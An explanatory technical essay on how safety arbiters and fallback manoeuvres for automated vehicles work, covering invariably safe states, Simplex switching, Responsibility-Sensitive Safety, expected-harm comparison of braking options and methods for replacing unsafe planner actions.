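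The proof does not cover component faults. The 2018 paper assumes redundant hardware and does not examine whether the car's software is correct. The induction therefore applies directly to a vehicle whose lane change has failed a safety check, but much less directly to one that has lost its main power supply. A stored reserve plan may still help after a sensor failure because it already allows for what other road users might do, but the car must know its own position and be able to steer and brake.

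### States with no way out

A vehicle is in an inevitable collision state when every trajectory open to it ends in a collision. The collision may still be several seconds away. In the worked example, the car would be in such a state after the second idle if it could brake no harder than 6 m/s² and had no room to steer.

With good tyres and 9.8 m/s² of braking, however, the vehicle could stop in 20.4 m and would still avoid a crash. An arbiter's rejection of an action therefore shows only that the reserve plans it considered would fail, not that the action would lead to a crash.

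Avoiding inevitable collision states describes exactly what a safe planner should do, but these states are hard to compute. The software would have to check every trajectory the vehicle could take against every possible movement of other road users, indefinitely far into the future. According to Pek and Althoff, most methods reduce the work by assuming a single predicted trajectory for each road user, so the result can be wrong if someone moves differently.

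Their own approach starts from states known to be safe. They call a state invariably safe if the vehicle can travel from it, without a collision, to another invariably safe state. Because this definition is circular without a starting point, they start with a vehicle standing still behind a stopped vehicle in a place where it is allowed to stand. The method then works backwards in small time steps, adding each state from which the vehicle can reach the set already found.

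Even that takes too long while driving, so the software uses two shortcuts. A state counts as safe if the vehicle is far enough back to brake behind the one ahead, or far enough back to swerve into a neighbouring lane where it will again have a safe distance. For a stationary obstacle, the first distance is the ordinary stopping distance, including the delay of the brakes. The second is

v·(t_s + √(2w/a_y))

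where v is the car's speed, t_s the delay of the steering, w the sideways distance to the next lane and a_y the sideways acceleration. With delays of 0.3 seconds, a lane 3.5 m away and 6 m/s² in either direction, a car at 20 m/s needs 39.3 m to brake but only 27.6 m to swerve. At 10 m/s it needs 11.3 m to brake and 13.8 m to swerve. Swerving becomes the shorter option above about 47 km/h, provided the neighbouring lane is free.

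The two shortcuts err on the side of caution because they miss some safe states, such as those from which only combined braking and steering would work. Their computing time grows only linearly with the number of road users.

A vehicle's time to react is the last moment at which it can be following its proposed trajectory and still have an escape. In the worked example this is 0.58 seconds, so half-second steps leave little of it unused. In the worst-case work that accompanies their driving study, Koschi and colleagues calculated an upper limit for the time to react in three simulated scenes. At a T-junction with three other vehicles, no escape existed after 0.5 seconds, and the latest escape their planner found began at 0.3 seconds.

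### From highway simulation to a test car

Researchers call this kind of reserve plan a fail-safe trajectory. *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Magdici and Althoff, 2016) combines it with an ordinary comfortable plan. The planner predicts the most likely path of the vehicle ahead and plans a smooth trajectory around it. It then plans an emergency manoeuvre that starts a short way along that trajectory and avoids everywhere the vehicle ahead could reach.

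The planner was simulated on recorded traffic from a Los Angeles freeway. In one scene, the automated car started at 20 m/s, 37 m behind a vehicle travelling at 13.5 m/s. After 4.5 seconds, the vehicle ahead unexpectedly moved left. When the car used a planner that considered only the most likely path and kept no emergency manoeuvre in reserve, it crashed into that vehicle.

Pek and Althoff's 2021 version ran on a BMW 7 Series in 127 driving experiments. It extends the proposed action to the last moment when an escape is still possible, starts the fallback plan there, and requires that plan to end in an invariably safe state. The software tries braking first and plans a swerve if braking alone would not avoid a collision.

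In one experiment, a replacement planner commanded random speeds and weaved from side to side. It accelerated the car to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy vehicle without reacting to it, and the reserve plan stopped the car directly in front of the dummy. In another, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the test car swerved onto the shoulder. A third used a foam pedestrian, timed so that the car had to swerve into the next lane before stopping. The checks in these three experiments took 13, 26 and 23 milliseconds. The car avoided a collision in all 127 experiments, although the other moving traffic was simulated.

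Starting the fallback plan as late as possible keeps interventions rare, but it means the vehicle must brake harder to stop. In the worked example, delaying braking by half a second raises the required deceleration from 4.4 to 5.7 m/s². Harder braking also makes it more difficult for the driver behind to stop in time, which the proof does not account for. Pek and Althoff's method smooths the braking where possible for passenger comfort.

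### Checking plans in city traffic

City streets are harder because more people can cross the car's path. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, tested the method on recordings of real urban traffic. Its goal, which they call "legal safety", is that the vehicle never causes an accident as long as other road users follow the traffic rules.

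In the account by Koschi and colleagues, the simulated car considered a new trajectory every 0.6 seconds, and the calculations took 177 milliseconds on average. Each reserve plan had to stop the car in a designated area, such as the right-hand lane well away from a junction.

One recording showed a left turn with oncoming vehicles and a cyclist. For about three seconds, the software could not verify any trajectory through the junction, because an oncoming vehicle might have reached the car before the cyclist cleared the way. The car followed a reserve plan to stop before the junction. Once the cyclist had passed, the software verified a new trajectory, and the car completed its turn ahead of the oncoming traffic.

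The researchers repeated the test with a planner that ignored all other road users, to imitate a learning system that had not yet learned to avoid collisions. The car still turned safely, braking at no more than 6 m/s² and stopping for less than two seconds.

In the second recording, a pedestrian looking at his phone walked into the road. The car slowed and let him cross because its first reserve plan already allowed for this. However, the researchers had relaxed the traffic rules that the prediction assumed this particular pedestrian would follow. On a real street, the software would have to recognise for itself which people might step out.

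Pek and Althoff (2021) measured how often such a system would intervene. They drove a 17 km route near Munich four times during afternoon commuter traffic and later ran the software on the data, treating the human driver's inputs as the proposed actions. In the drive they report, which had the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) would have led to the reserve plan.

| Reason for the rejection | Number | Pek and Althoff's verdict |
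|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| Very uncertain picture of the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the lane | 3 | Justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | Unjustified |
| Software failed to find a plan that existed | 14 | Unjustified |
| Another vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | Unjustified |

More than half of the interventions were unnecessary, but they were short. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. From the route's average speed of about 44 km/h, that is a deceleration of roughly 2 m/s², comparable to ordinary braking. Pek and Althoff think the passengers would not have noticed immediately. A driver close behind might have, but the data cannot show this because the car never carried out any of these interventions.

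### Simplex: deciding in advance when to switch

The planners described so far calculate a new reserve plan while driving. The Simplex architecture, used in many kinds of machine, instead relies on a backup controller that engineers have analysed beforehand. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify, normally runs the machine. A simpler, verified controller serves as the backup, and a decision module, the safety arbiter in this design, switches between them.

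The decision module needs the backup's region of attraction, the set of states from which the backup is certain to bring the machine back under control. The high-performance controller may continue as long as the machine will stay inside a safe part of this region. If the next step might take the machine outside that part, the backup takes over. In the braking example, the region contains every combination of speed and free road from which the car can stop.

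Engineers can rarely calculate the exact region from which the backup can recover. If their estimate is too large, the decision module may switch too late for the backup to recover. If it is too small, the module switches sooner and more often than necessary, which loses much of the benefit of the better controller. Estimates that have to cover all conditions tend to be small, because the worst condition sets the limit. This is like using a car's braking distance on ice when the road is dry.

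Jäger and colleagues reduce this problem in two ways. Before the machine runs, they divide the possible operating conditions into parts and certify a region for each. The decision module then assembles the region that fits the current conditions. They also provide several backup controllers, because one may be able to recover from a state that another cannot. The module can switch backups during a recovery, for example to shorten it.

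The design was tested in two kinds of simulation and on a real wheeled robot following a path. It kept the robot safe when faults were injected and when the main controller had been trained to imitate demonstrations. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is much faster than planning a new trajectory because most of the computation is already done.

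The robot is a simpler case than a car in traffic. Its region covers only how far the robot may be from its path and how far its heading may differ from the path's direction. A road vehicle would need a region that also covers the positions and speeds of other road users, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

Jäger and colleagues prefer switching between two controllers over using a safety filter or blending the controllers' commands. A safety filter changes the proposed command as little as possible, but near the edge of the safe region it may turn on and off rapidly and wear out the motors. Blending gives smoother commands, but the two controllers can cancel each other out. If one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average is straight ahead.

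### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A third approach, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), sets a minimum distance to each nearby road user and prescribes a response when the distance becomes too short. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver assistance company Mobileye, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) to express the legal duty of care mathematically. They started from rules such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly.

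For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum distance is

d_min = max{0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)}

This is the earlier two-car formula, except that the rear car might accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than b_max. The rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f.

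If the distance falls below this minimum, the situation is dangerous and the rear car must make a "proper response". During the response time it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that it must brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not start moving while the situation is still dangerous. The proof is again by induction. A collision can happen only after the distance becomes unsafe, and the proper response prevents one until the situation is safe again.

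The result depends heavily on how hard the front car might brake. In the table, both cars travel at 20 m/s, and the rear car responds in half a second, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and then brakes at 6 m/s².

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Minimum distance | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 13.7 m | 0.68 s |
| 8 m/s² | 22.0 m | 1.10 s |
| 10 m/s² | 27.0 m | 1.35 s |
| No limit | 47.0 m | 2.35 s |

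In the last row, the rear car treats the front car as already stationary. This row is the acceleration from the worked example, which needed 47 m when only 45 m was free. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally under this assumption. They want regulators to choose the values, and they accept that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than the chosen limit.

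Pek and Althoff object that RSS relies on others following common-sense rules that they may break in reality. Their own method predicts a wider range of behaviour but also needs limits. In the 2021 experiments, they assumed that other vehicles would not accelerate or brake at more than 5 m/s², while their own car braked at up to 4 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay. With these values, their formula gives a safe distance of 9 m if both cars travel at 50 km/h. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², which many cars can do on a dry road, the distance needed is 16 m. I therefore think the two methods differ less in the strength of their guarantees than in how much behaviour each covers.

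### Safe on paper and hit from behind

None of these guarantees means that the vehicle will never be in a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by others on a multi-lane road. It cannot stop one of them from steering into it, and could rule this out only by staying parked. The researchers promise that the car will not cause an accident, and legal safety is much the same guarantee. Pek told Inverse, a news site, that the 2020 method makes a passenger "100 percent safe against legal safety". The method does not protect against someone who deliberately drives into traffic.

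The most important gap in fallbacks is how they treat the vehicle behind. Magdici and Althoff leave vehicles behind the car out of their calculation because each driver is responsible for not hitting the vehicle in front. Pek and Althoff also leave out vehicles behind the car in its current lane, but they consider those behind it in a lane it is about to enter. In RSS, only the rear car is responsible for keeping its distance.

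RSS does not require the front car to speed up when another car approaches fast from behind, for a technical reason as well as a legal one. RSS examines each pair of vehicles separately and applies the strictest resulting limit on acceleration. If the front car also had to speed up, one pair could require it to accelerate while another required it to brake. RSS would then need a calculation that covered all the vehicles together, and a different proof.

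A reserve plan can therefore pass every check and still end in the kind of rear-end crash that the two-car calculation predicts. The proof still holds because the driver behind was following too closely, but the people in both cars may be hurt.

One remedy is to base the fallback on gentler braking. With 45 m of free road and half-second steps, a fallback that brakes at 3 m/s² limits the car to 15 m/s, compared with 20.4 m/s for one that brakes at 6 m/s². The limit is about 19 km/h lower, but the fallback is easier on the driver behind. The car can still keep the harder stop for an emergency, so it then has to choose among several acceptable plans.

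### Does planning for the worst make a car timid?

A car that allows for everything other road users could physically do would hardly move. On a two-lane road, an oncoming driver could steer across the centre line, so no speed would be safe. A pedestrian who can walk at 2 m/s in any direction might be anywhere within 6 m after three seconds, which would make it impossible to drive past a busy pavement. Koschi and colleagues agree that such predictions restrict the vehicle too much.

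The prediction excludes movements that break traffic rules, such as driving the wrong way, leaving the road or changing into an oncoming lane, but it allows for slight speeding. The software normally assumes that pedestrians will stay off the road except at crossings, but if one is walking towards the road, it includes the possibility that he or she will cross. If the programmers forget a rule, the car becomes more cautious, not less safe, because the software allows for more movements than it needs to. For example, missing right-of-way rules caused 33 unnecessary interventions.

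Other road users could still make any movement that the software excludes, so Koschi and colleagues have it monitor them for violations. When a driver makes an illegal lane change, the software adds this to the prediction and searches for a new reserve plan, but it may find none. In their earlier tests, the predicted areas contained every recorded movement of 389 pedestrians on a street in Zurich. This is good evidence that the predictions hold for people who are walking, but the standard settings assume a top speed of 2 m/s, and a child who runs into the road may exceed it before the software can adjust.

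The other reply is to use the worst case only for the reserve plan. The planner can choose a comfortable trajectory based on what others will probably do. Only the first part of that trajectory, followed by the reserve plan, has to be safe against everything in the worst-case prediction. A car can therefore approach a junction at normal speed while it is unclear whether an oncoming driver will turn, as long as it can stop if the driver does.

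The available results suggest that this works reasonably well. In *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, an article from the Technical University of Munich, Althoff reports that simulations showed no loss of driving performance with software that looked three to six seconds ahead. In the user studies of adaptive cruise control in Pek's *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020), people reported feeling safer and more comfortable with the safety layer. The 1.64% rejection rate was the highest among four drives.

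All of this evidence comes from the group that developed the method, and most of it from recorded traffic, in which nobody can react to the automated car. In the Munich drives, a human drove the car and the method never restricted the driver's actions. If an automated car had left larger gaps or hesitated at junctions, other drivers might have cut in front of it and caused further interventions.

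## Comparing the fallback with the action it replaces

When an arbiter has several fallback plans, the one that stops the car soonest may not do the least harm. It may even do more harm than the action the arbiter rejected, so the arbiter has to predict the consequences of the fallback as carefully as those of the proposed action.

### Scoring every candidate the same way

The comparison has six steps:

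1. List the candidates: the proposed action, idling, and each fallback the car can still carry out, such as braking at two or three different rates.
2. Predict the outcome of each with the same model, from the same starting estimate and over the same number of seconds.
3. Include the following vehicle, with its driver's reaction time, in every prediction.
4. Continue each prediction past the first step, to the end of the manoeuvre if possible.
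5. Multiply the probability of each collision by its severity, and add up the results for each candidate.
6. Repeat the calculation with other plausible values for anything uncertain, such as grip or reaction time, and see whether the ranking changes.

For example, a car comes up behind a slower vehicle and its planner proposes a lane change. The arbiter rejects any action with a collision probability above 1%. The numbers in the table are invented, with harm proportional to the square of the impact speed because crash energy is too.

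| Candidate | Collision probability | Impact speed | Score | Within the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed lane change | 2% | 8 m/s | 0.02 × 64 = 1.28 | No |
| Full braking | 10% | 6 m/s | 0.10 × 36 = 3.6 | No |
| Moderate braking | 1% | 5 m/s | 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 | Yes |

The arbiter is right to reject the lane change, but if its only fallback is full braking, the override nearly triples the expected harm. Moderate braking would reduce the expected harm by about four-fifths compared with the lane change.

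If moderate braking were not available, the lane change would be the best option left, even though it fails the limit. An arbiter that compares candidates would have to allow it. This suggests using the limit to decide when to look for a better action, and the scores to decide which action the car takes.

Ranking the candidate actions by collision probability alone can put them in the wrong order. If each score is the probability multiplied by the square of the impact speed, a 3% chance of a collision at 3 m/s scores 0.27, while a 1% chance at 10 m/s scores 1.0. Squaring the speed gives only a rough measure of harm, since hitting a pedestrian at 5 m/s does far more harm than hitting the back of a car at the same speed. A score used in practice would need a separate severity curve for each kind of road user.

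The sixth step can change the answer. Suppose the figures for moderate braking assume that the driver behind reacts normally, and a slow driver changes them to 6% at 6 m/s. The score rises to 2.16, which is worse than the lane change. If one driver in five is that slow, the average score is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 2.16 = 0.63, and moderate braking still wins. An arbiter that ranks by the worst case would choose the lane change instead, provided no similar case raises the lane change's score. The designer therefore has to decide in advance whether the arbiter ranks actions by average or worst-case score.

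The cautious version of Or's check is also based on the worst case. This makes sense only if the fallback must pass the same check, because a sensor fault that hides the lane to the left may also hide the car behind.

### What existing systems compare

Some recent designs apply the test only to the proposed action. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the arbiter predicts the results of the planner's command over several steps. If any predicted state is unsafe or would prevent the vehicle from completing its mission, the arbiter rejects the command and substitutes cautious lane following at a lower speed. This rule does not ensure that the fallback is better than the rejected command.

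Other designs do look for a better alternative but differ on what to do if they find none. *RiskWorld* (2026) describes a system that replaces a risky trajectory only if another one meets its conditions, and otherwise keeps the original. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a rule-based checker tests the planner's trajectories and then a series of recovery manoeuvres. If none passes, the car stops. Neither system has evidence that its default, continuing or stopping, is the less harmful choice.

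*AutoAgent0* also tested a check with a plain, cautious fallback on simulated routes with unusual hazards. This setup cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the share of routes completed successfully fell from 63.4% to 60.0%. Better perception then reduced collisions to 0.050 and raised success to 74.0%. Adding the recovery manoeuvres raised success to 83.4%, but collisions rose to 0.145 because the car now tried to drive around obstacles instead of waiting behind them.

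Whether that last step is an improvement depends on what the score counts. *AutoAgent0* uses a score that covers progress along the route as well as collisions and lane keeping. In tests of other arbiters with this score, a corrective action sometimes scored lower than the original plan. A designer who includes progress in the score has to decide how much risk of injury is acceptable to avoid a given delay. It is safer to rank candidates by harm first and use progress only to choose between those that are about equally safe.

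### Predicting the driver behind

The third step is easy to get wrong because the result depends heavily on the assumed driver. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) used highway-env to copy a simulated scene, make the front car brake in the copy, and record how close the car behind came. An arbiter needs this information before it brakes. The car behind was controlled by the intelligent driver model, as in the Brettin simulation.

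A pilot run with the model's default settings produced no contact because the simulated driver always kept a very large gap. An arbiter using those settings would score every hard stop as harmless to the car behind. The researchers therefore ran 4,200 braking tests with drivers ranging from timid to aggressive, to include the short gaps that real drivers leave.

The opposite error is to assume that the driver behind never reacts. A constant-velocity forecast does this because it holds every other vehicle at its current speed and direction. This makes braking look more dangerous than it is, so an arbiter that relies on the forecast may keep the car moving when it should slow down.

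### Jev-AD and the two-second forecast

Jev-AD, the system Qu and colleagues built, forecasts the next two seconds for each command, assuming that the car carries out the command for one half-second step and then idles for three more steps. A small language model makes the forecasts from a text description of the scene, predicting the movements of up to nine vehicles, including their reactions to the car.

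In the merging tests, a second automated car chooses its action at the same moment. The forecast covers every action the model rates as at least 20% likely for that car, and keeps the most severe outcome. Ordinary code then checks whether the cars collide and calculates the shortest time to collision with the vehicle ahead or behind. A time under 1.5 seconds counts as dangerous. The planner receives these results in words and picks the safe command that best suits the passenger's request.

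Qu and colleagues ran the same planner with different information to see how much the forecasts helped. The table shows the share of 500 trials that ended in a collision, in simulated merging and in replayed recordings of two Californian freeways.

| Information the planner received | Simulated merging | Replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the present scene only | 26.0% | 48.2% |
| Constant-velocity forecast | 2.8% | 1.8% |
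| Jev-AD's learned forecast | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Forecast from a copy of the simulator | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from using a forecast, whether learned or constant-velocity. The difference between the two is within the margin of error, and a different one does better in each setting.

The learned forecast helped mainly when the car had to stop. In the merging tests, after a request to stop, the constant-velocity forecast predicted that slowing down would risk a rear-end collision in 36% of decisions, compared with 9% for the learned forecast. The car stopped in all 100 trials with the learned forecast and in 90 of 100 with constant velocity. On a simulated roundabout, stopping took 2.2 seconds with the learned forecast and 8.3 seconds with constant velocity. These stopping results may matter more to a designer of fallbacks than the collision figures, because an arbiter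 that overestimates the danger of braking will hold back when braking is the right response.

A two-second forecast is too short to show many of the collisions a stop can cause. Suppose an automated car brakes from 50 km/h at 3.41 m/s², and a driver following 1.5 seconds behind takes two seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The cars collide after about four seconds, with the rear car moving 25 km/h faster than the front one. After two seconds they are still 14 m apart with a time to collision of 2.1 seconds, so a two-second forecast would show neither a collision nor a danger.

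Jev-AD's forecasts do not cover a full stop. In the merging tests, the command to go slower lowers the target speed by about 5 m/s, and idling then holds the new target. A stop from 50 km/h therefore takes several such commands, each with its own forecast. The planner has no forecast of the whole manoeuvre or of where the car will come to rest, which could be on a level crossing.

Eight of Jev-AD's 12 collisions in simulated merging involved a car trapped near the end of the ramp, where every command had looked dangerous for several steps. Only one collision followed a choice that broke the instruction to prefer safe commands, so an arbiter that enforced the instruction would have changed little. A comparison can only find the best option still available, but checking earlier on the ramp that the car still had a reserve plan might have kept it from getting trapped.

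The results also come from favourable conditions. The planner received exact positions from the simulator instead of uncertain ones from sensors, and the forecasts include no estimate of uncertainty. The simulated drivers followed the intelligent driver model, which can understate the risk of rear-end collisions. The collision rate stayed at 1.8% to 3.0% when these drivers were more aggressive, which is reassuring, but Qu and colleagues have not tested the system on a vehicle.

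### Choosing how hard to brake

If the only decision left is how hard to brake, the comparison is simple enough to run on a very cheap computer. Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues (2020), in *Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver*, choose a single deceleration between 1 and 9 m/s² that balances the danger from behind against the danger ahead.

Suppose a car on a slip road is travelling at 60 km/h, 45 m before the road joins a busy highway. It must brake at 3.1 m/s² or more to stop short of the highway. A second car follows 20 m behind at the same speed, and its driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². The front car can brake at up to 4.9 m/s² without being hit, according to the two-car formula. Any rate between those limits keeps the front car off the highway and avoids a rear-end collision.

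The planner prepares this stop before anything has failed, and the failure could come at any moment before the next update, a quarter of a second later. By then the car will have travelled another 4.2 m, which raises the lower limit to 3.4 m/s². If the second car is only 6 m behind, the upper limit drops to 2.8 m/s² and no braking rate avoids both collisions.

The method can still choose in that situation because it works with degrees of risk instead of fixed limits. It takes a map W(t, s), which assigns a penalty to being at distance s along the path at time t. The penalty is high where another vehicle is likely to be and at places where the car should not stop. For a deceleration a and a failure at time t_f, the total penalty is

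P(a, t_f) = ∫ W(t, s(t)) dt

where s(t) is the car's position as it drives on until t_f and then brakes at a. The integral covers the next ten seconds. The planner averages P over all failure times before the next update and selects the deceleration with the lowest average. Most of the calculation is the same for every deceleration, so the software does it once and then needs only a few subtractions for each candidate.

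*General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, by Beyerer, Doll and colleagues, describes an emergency stop for cars that have lost all their electronics, for example in a lightning strike. A pressurised hydraulic cylinder can apply the brakes through an adjustable valve. While the electronics work, the planner keeps adjusting the valve to suit the traffic. If they fail, another valve opens automatically and the car brakes at the last setting, with the steering wheel held at its current angle. The car needs no sensors or computer after the failure because the planner has already set the valve.

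As a car approaches a level crossing, the best valve setting brings it to a hard stop before the rails. Once that is no longer possible, the best setting brings it to a gentle stop beyond them. The valve takes up to 0.08 seconds to move, and if the electronics fail during that time, it freezes at an intermediate setting that could leave the car on the rails. Beyerer and colleagues added a switch that applies a constant default, such as full braking, while the valve moves through a dangerous range. On a Raspberry Pi 3B, a hobbyist's computer, the basic planner took around 30 milliseconds and the version with the switch took about 120 milliseconds.

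In 70 test stops from 30 to 70 km/h, the prototype's braking was repeatable to within 6 m. In separate runs with the steering wheel held straight, the car's sideways position after 90 m had a standard deviation of just under 1 m, so a car in a 3.5 m lane could easily end up partly outside it. The researchers had not yet built the device that holds the wheel. They give no estimate of how many crashes the system would prevent, because they had no realistic model of how other drivers would react.

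### The case for a fixed default

Many designers would choose a single fallback for every override, such as braking at a set rate in the present lane. Engineers can measure its stopping distance on a test track and check it by calculation for every speed. Other drivers can learn what to expect. The fallback also doesn't need working perception, which matters because a perception fault may have caused the override.

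According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, shared failures of sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the permission for an action and the assumptions behind the fallback. For example, if a radar reports a stationary object that does not exist, the false report could lead the arbiter to reject idling and then lead the comparison to favour the hardest braking. The vehicle would then brake hard with a real car behind it, because the system judged that car to be the smaller danger. A default of moderate braking would have limited the damage.

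Full braking is often a good default too. Beyerer and colleagues, who built an alternative to it, expect it to be the safest choice in most low-speed city situations on dry roads, but to cause serious risks on wet roads or on highways with a vehicle close behind.

A fixed stop cannot deal with every hazard, however good the warning. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested monitors that always respond to a high detected risk by braking the car to a standstill. In simulated scenarios with another road user approaching fast from the front, the car still collided in 43.6% of runs with one version of the monitor and 55.6% with another. Braking reduces the speed of such an impact, but the stopped car remains in the other road user's path.

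There is also evidence that people find the default acceptable. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) asked 1,638 people about a self-driving car that must either brake in its lane or swerve. Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?* gives the details. Staying in the lane might hit a pedestrian, with a probability of 20%, 50% or 80%. Swerving might hit a bystander on the pavement, with a probability of 50% or one the car could not estimate. More than 85% of participants preferred that the car stay in its lane, and about 70% preferred this when the bystander's risk was unknown. With both risks at 50%, participants still found staying more acceptable.

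In a second experiment, participants judged the car after learning what had happened. About 40% preferred swerving when it had harmed nobody, but fewer than 20% did when the car had hit someone. How they judged staying in the lane did not depend on the outcome. Meder and colleagues conclude that people regard braking in the lane as a reasonable default even when it does not minimise the expected loss.

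This finding is about blame and does not show that the default is safer. The scenario had no car behind, and staying always meant an emergency stop, so the answers don't help determine how hard to brake. They do suggest that a manufacturer will find it harder to defend a swerve that goes wrong than a stop that goes wrong, even if the evidence favored the swerve.

A design can combine a fixed default, which is easiest to justify when the predictor is faulty or late, with a comparison, which is easiest to justify when the predictor is working. The arbiter starts from a default that engineers have chosen for the type of road by running the same comparison over many recorded scenes. It departs from the default only if the sensors pass their own checks, the calculation finishes in time and another candidate scores better by a clear margin. The margin keeps small prediction errors from changing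 the car's behaviour. Beyerer and colleagues' switch is similar in that it holds the car at constant braking until a better setting is ready.

### When every option may end in a collision

Sometimes no candidate passes, usually because the hazard appeared too late. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserted objects into the path of a car in recorded drives. At the shortest look-ahead time, half a second, braking at up to 8 m/s² could not prevent the collision in 22% of cases from one data set and 28% from another. At longer look-ahead times, braking could prevent every collision.

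The direction of the hazard also matters. In simulations for *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026), about 30% of collisions with a braking car ahead were unavoidable, compared with 73% of collisions with road users crossing the car's path. The simulated scenes were deliberately difficult, so these shares don't represent ordinary driving. The paper's monitor also failed to trigger braking in 24% of the avoidable crossing collisions, partly because its designers had set it to avoid false alarms.

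RSS has a rule for dangerous situations that another driver has caused: "If you can avoid an accident without causing another one, you must do it." Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply this rule once a situation is dangerous and the other driver has failed to respond properly. The car predicts that the other vehicle will keep its present acceleration or, if it is braking, keep braking until it stops. An evasive manoeuvre must avoid a collision under that prediction and end at a safe distance. It is legal only if its start is consistent with the car's ordinary duties to everyone else nearby and it stays within set limits on acceleration and braking. If a legal manoeuvre exists, the car must carry it out.

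This partly closes the gap in how RSS treats the vehicle behind. If a driver approaching fast from behind fails to brake and the road ahead is clear, accelerating may be a legal evasive manoeuvre, in which case the car must perform that manoeuvre or another legal one.

Later work adds swerving to the ordinary responses. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) compares the distance a car needs to swerve past another vehicle with the distance it needs to brake behind that vehicle. The swerving car must also keep safe distances from other vehicles. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the theory, notes that a car that can swerve as well as brake can satisfy a much weaker safety condition, so the rules restrict it less.

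The RSS definition covers only manoeuvres that avoid the collision completely, so the arbiter has to return to the scores to choose the milder of two crashes. Every candidate then fails the 1% limit, and the arbiter picks the one with the lowest expected harm.

Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, estimated how much steering can improve on braking alone. In their simulation, a truck blocks the road at a T-junction in front of a car travelling at 30 to 72 km/h. Across 1,165 combinations of speed and time to collision on a dry road, braking alone avoided the truck in 45%, and steering manoeuvres, including controlled skids, in 81%. The average impact speed fell from 18.9 to about 9 km/h. In 18.2% of the combinations, none of the manoeuvres they tried avoided the crash or made it less severe.

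The paper infers a cut of about 75% in impact energy from the lower average speed, but average speed does not determine energy. One crash at 20 km/h and one avoided crash have the same average speed as two crashes at 10 km/h, but twice the energy. The average also counts every combination equally, however common it is on real roads. The tests did not vary the traffic in other lanes, which an arbiter would have to consider because a swerve into an oncoming car could be much worse than the original crash.

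Whether steering helps depends on space and grip. In eight tests, Arab and colleagues found that swerving never helped when the gap beside the truck was narrow, while emergency braking reduced the harm in half of those cases. With one second to the collision and a friction coefficient below 0.3, about the level of packed snow, no manoeuvre avoided the truck at any speed. Braking is still worthwhile in those conditions. If a car at 50 km/h is 14 m from a stationary obstacle and the coefficient is 0.2, full braking only reduces the impact speed to 42 km/h, but that removes 28% of the harm under the square rule.

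## Selecting a replacement action

An arbiter that is meant to do better than a fixed stop needs a way to produce candidate actions to compare. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the available methods into three types. Replacement discards an unsafe action and executes a safe one instead. Projection changes the unsafe action just enough to make it safe. Masking removes unsafe actions from the planner's options before the planner chooses.

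The survey covers planners that use reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. Replacement and projection also suit other planners because they act only on the planner's output. All three methods need a check that never accepts an unsafe action, even if it sometimes rejects a safe one. They also need at least one safe action to exist, which is why the vehicle keeps a reserve plan.

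### One overtaking manoeuvre, three mechanisms

In the earlier street scene, the car is 30 m from the stopped van at 50 km/h when the planner proposes to overtake into the motorcycle's path without slowing. The car takes half a second to react, and the arbiter requires it to stop at least 2 m short of the van, so it must brake at 4.6 m/s² or harder. It can shift up to 0.5 m sideways without leaving its lane.

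An arbiter that uses replacement drops the overtaking manoeuvre. It can execute a prepared action, such as braking at 6 m/s² in the lane, which stops the car 7 m short of the van. Because the arbiter doesn't have to search for an action, the computing time stays the same however many actions the car has. Alternatively, the arbiter can pick a safe action at random. This helps in training because it exposes the planner to many different safe actions. On a street, however, the car might brake at 5 m/s² one day and 9 m/s² the next in the same situation, and drivers behind it could not learn what to expect.

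Replacement ignores the content of the proposal, so it may discard a useful part of it. If the planner had proposed to slow down and then overtake behind the motorcycle, but had mistimed this, a prepared stop would discard the maneuver along with the timing error.

Projection keeps as much of the proposal as it can. The arbiter solves

ã = argmin dist(a, â), over all safe actions â

where a is the proposed action, ã is the action the car executes and dist measures how different two actions are. In the street scene, the nearest safe action to "move left without braking" is to shift 0.5 m left and brake at exactly 4.6 m/s². This moves the car as far towards the motorcycle's lane as the rules allow and uses up all the spare braking distance. If the brakes deliver only 4.2 m/s², the car stops about 10 cm from the van.

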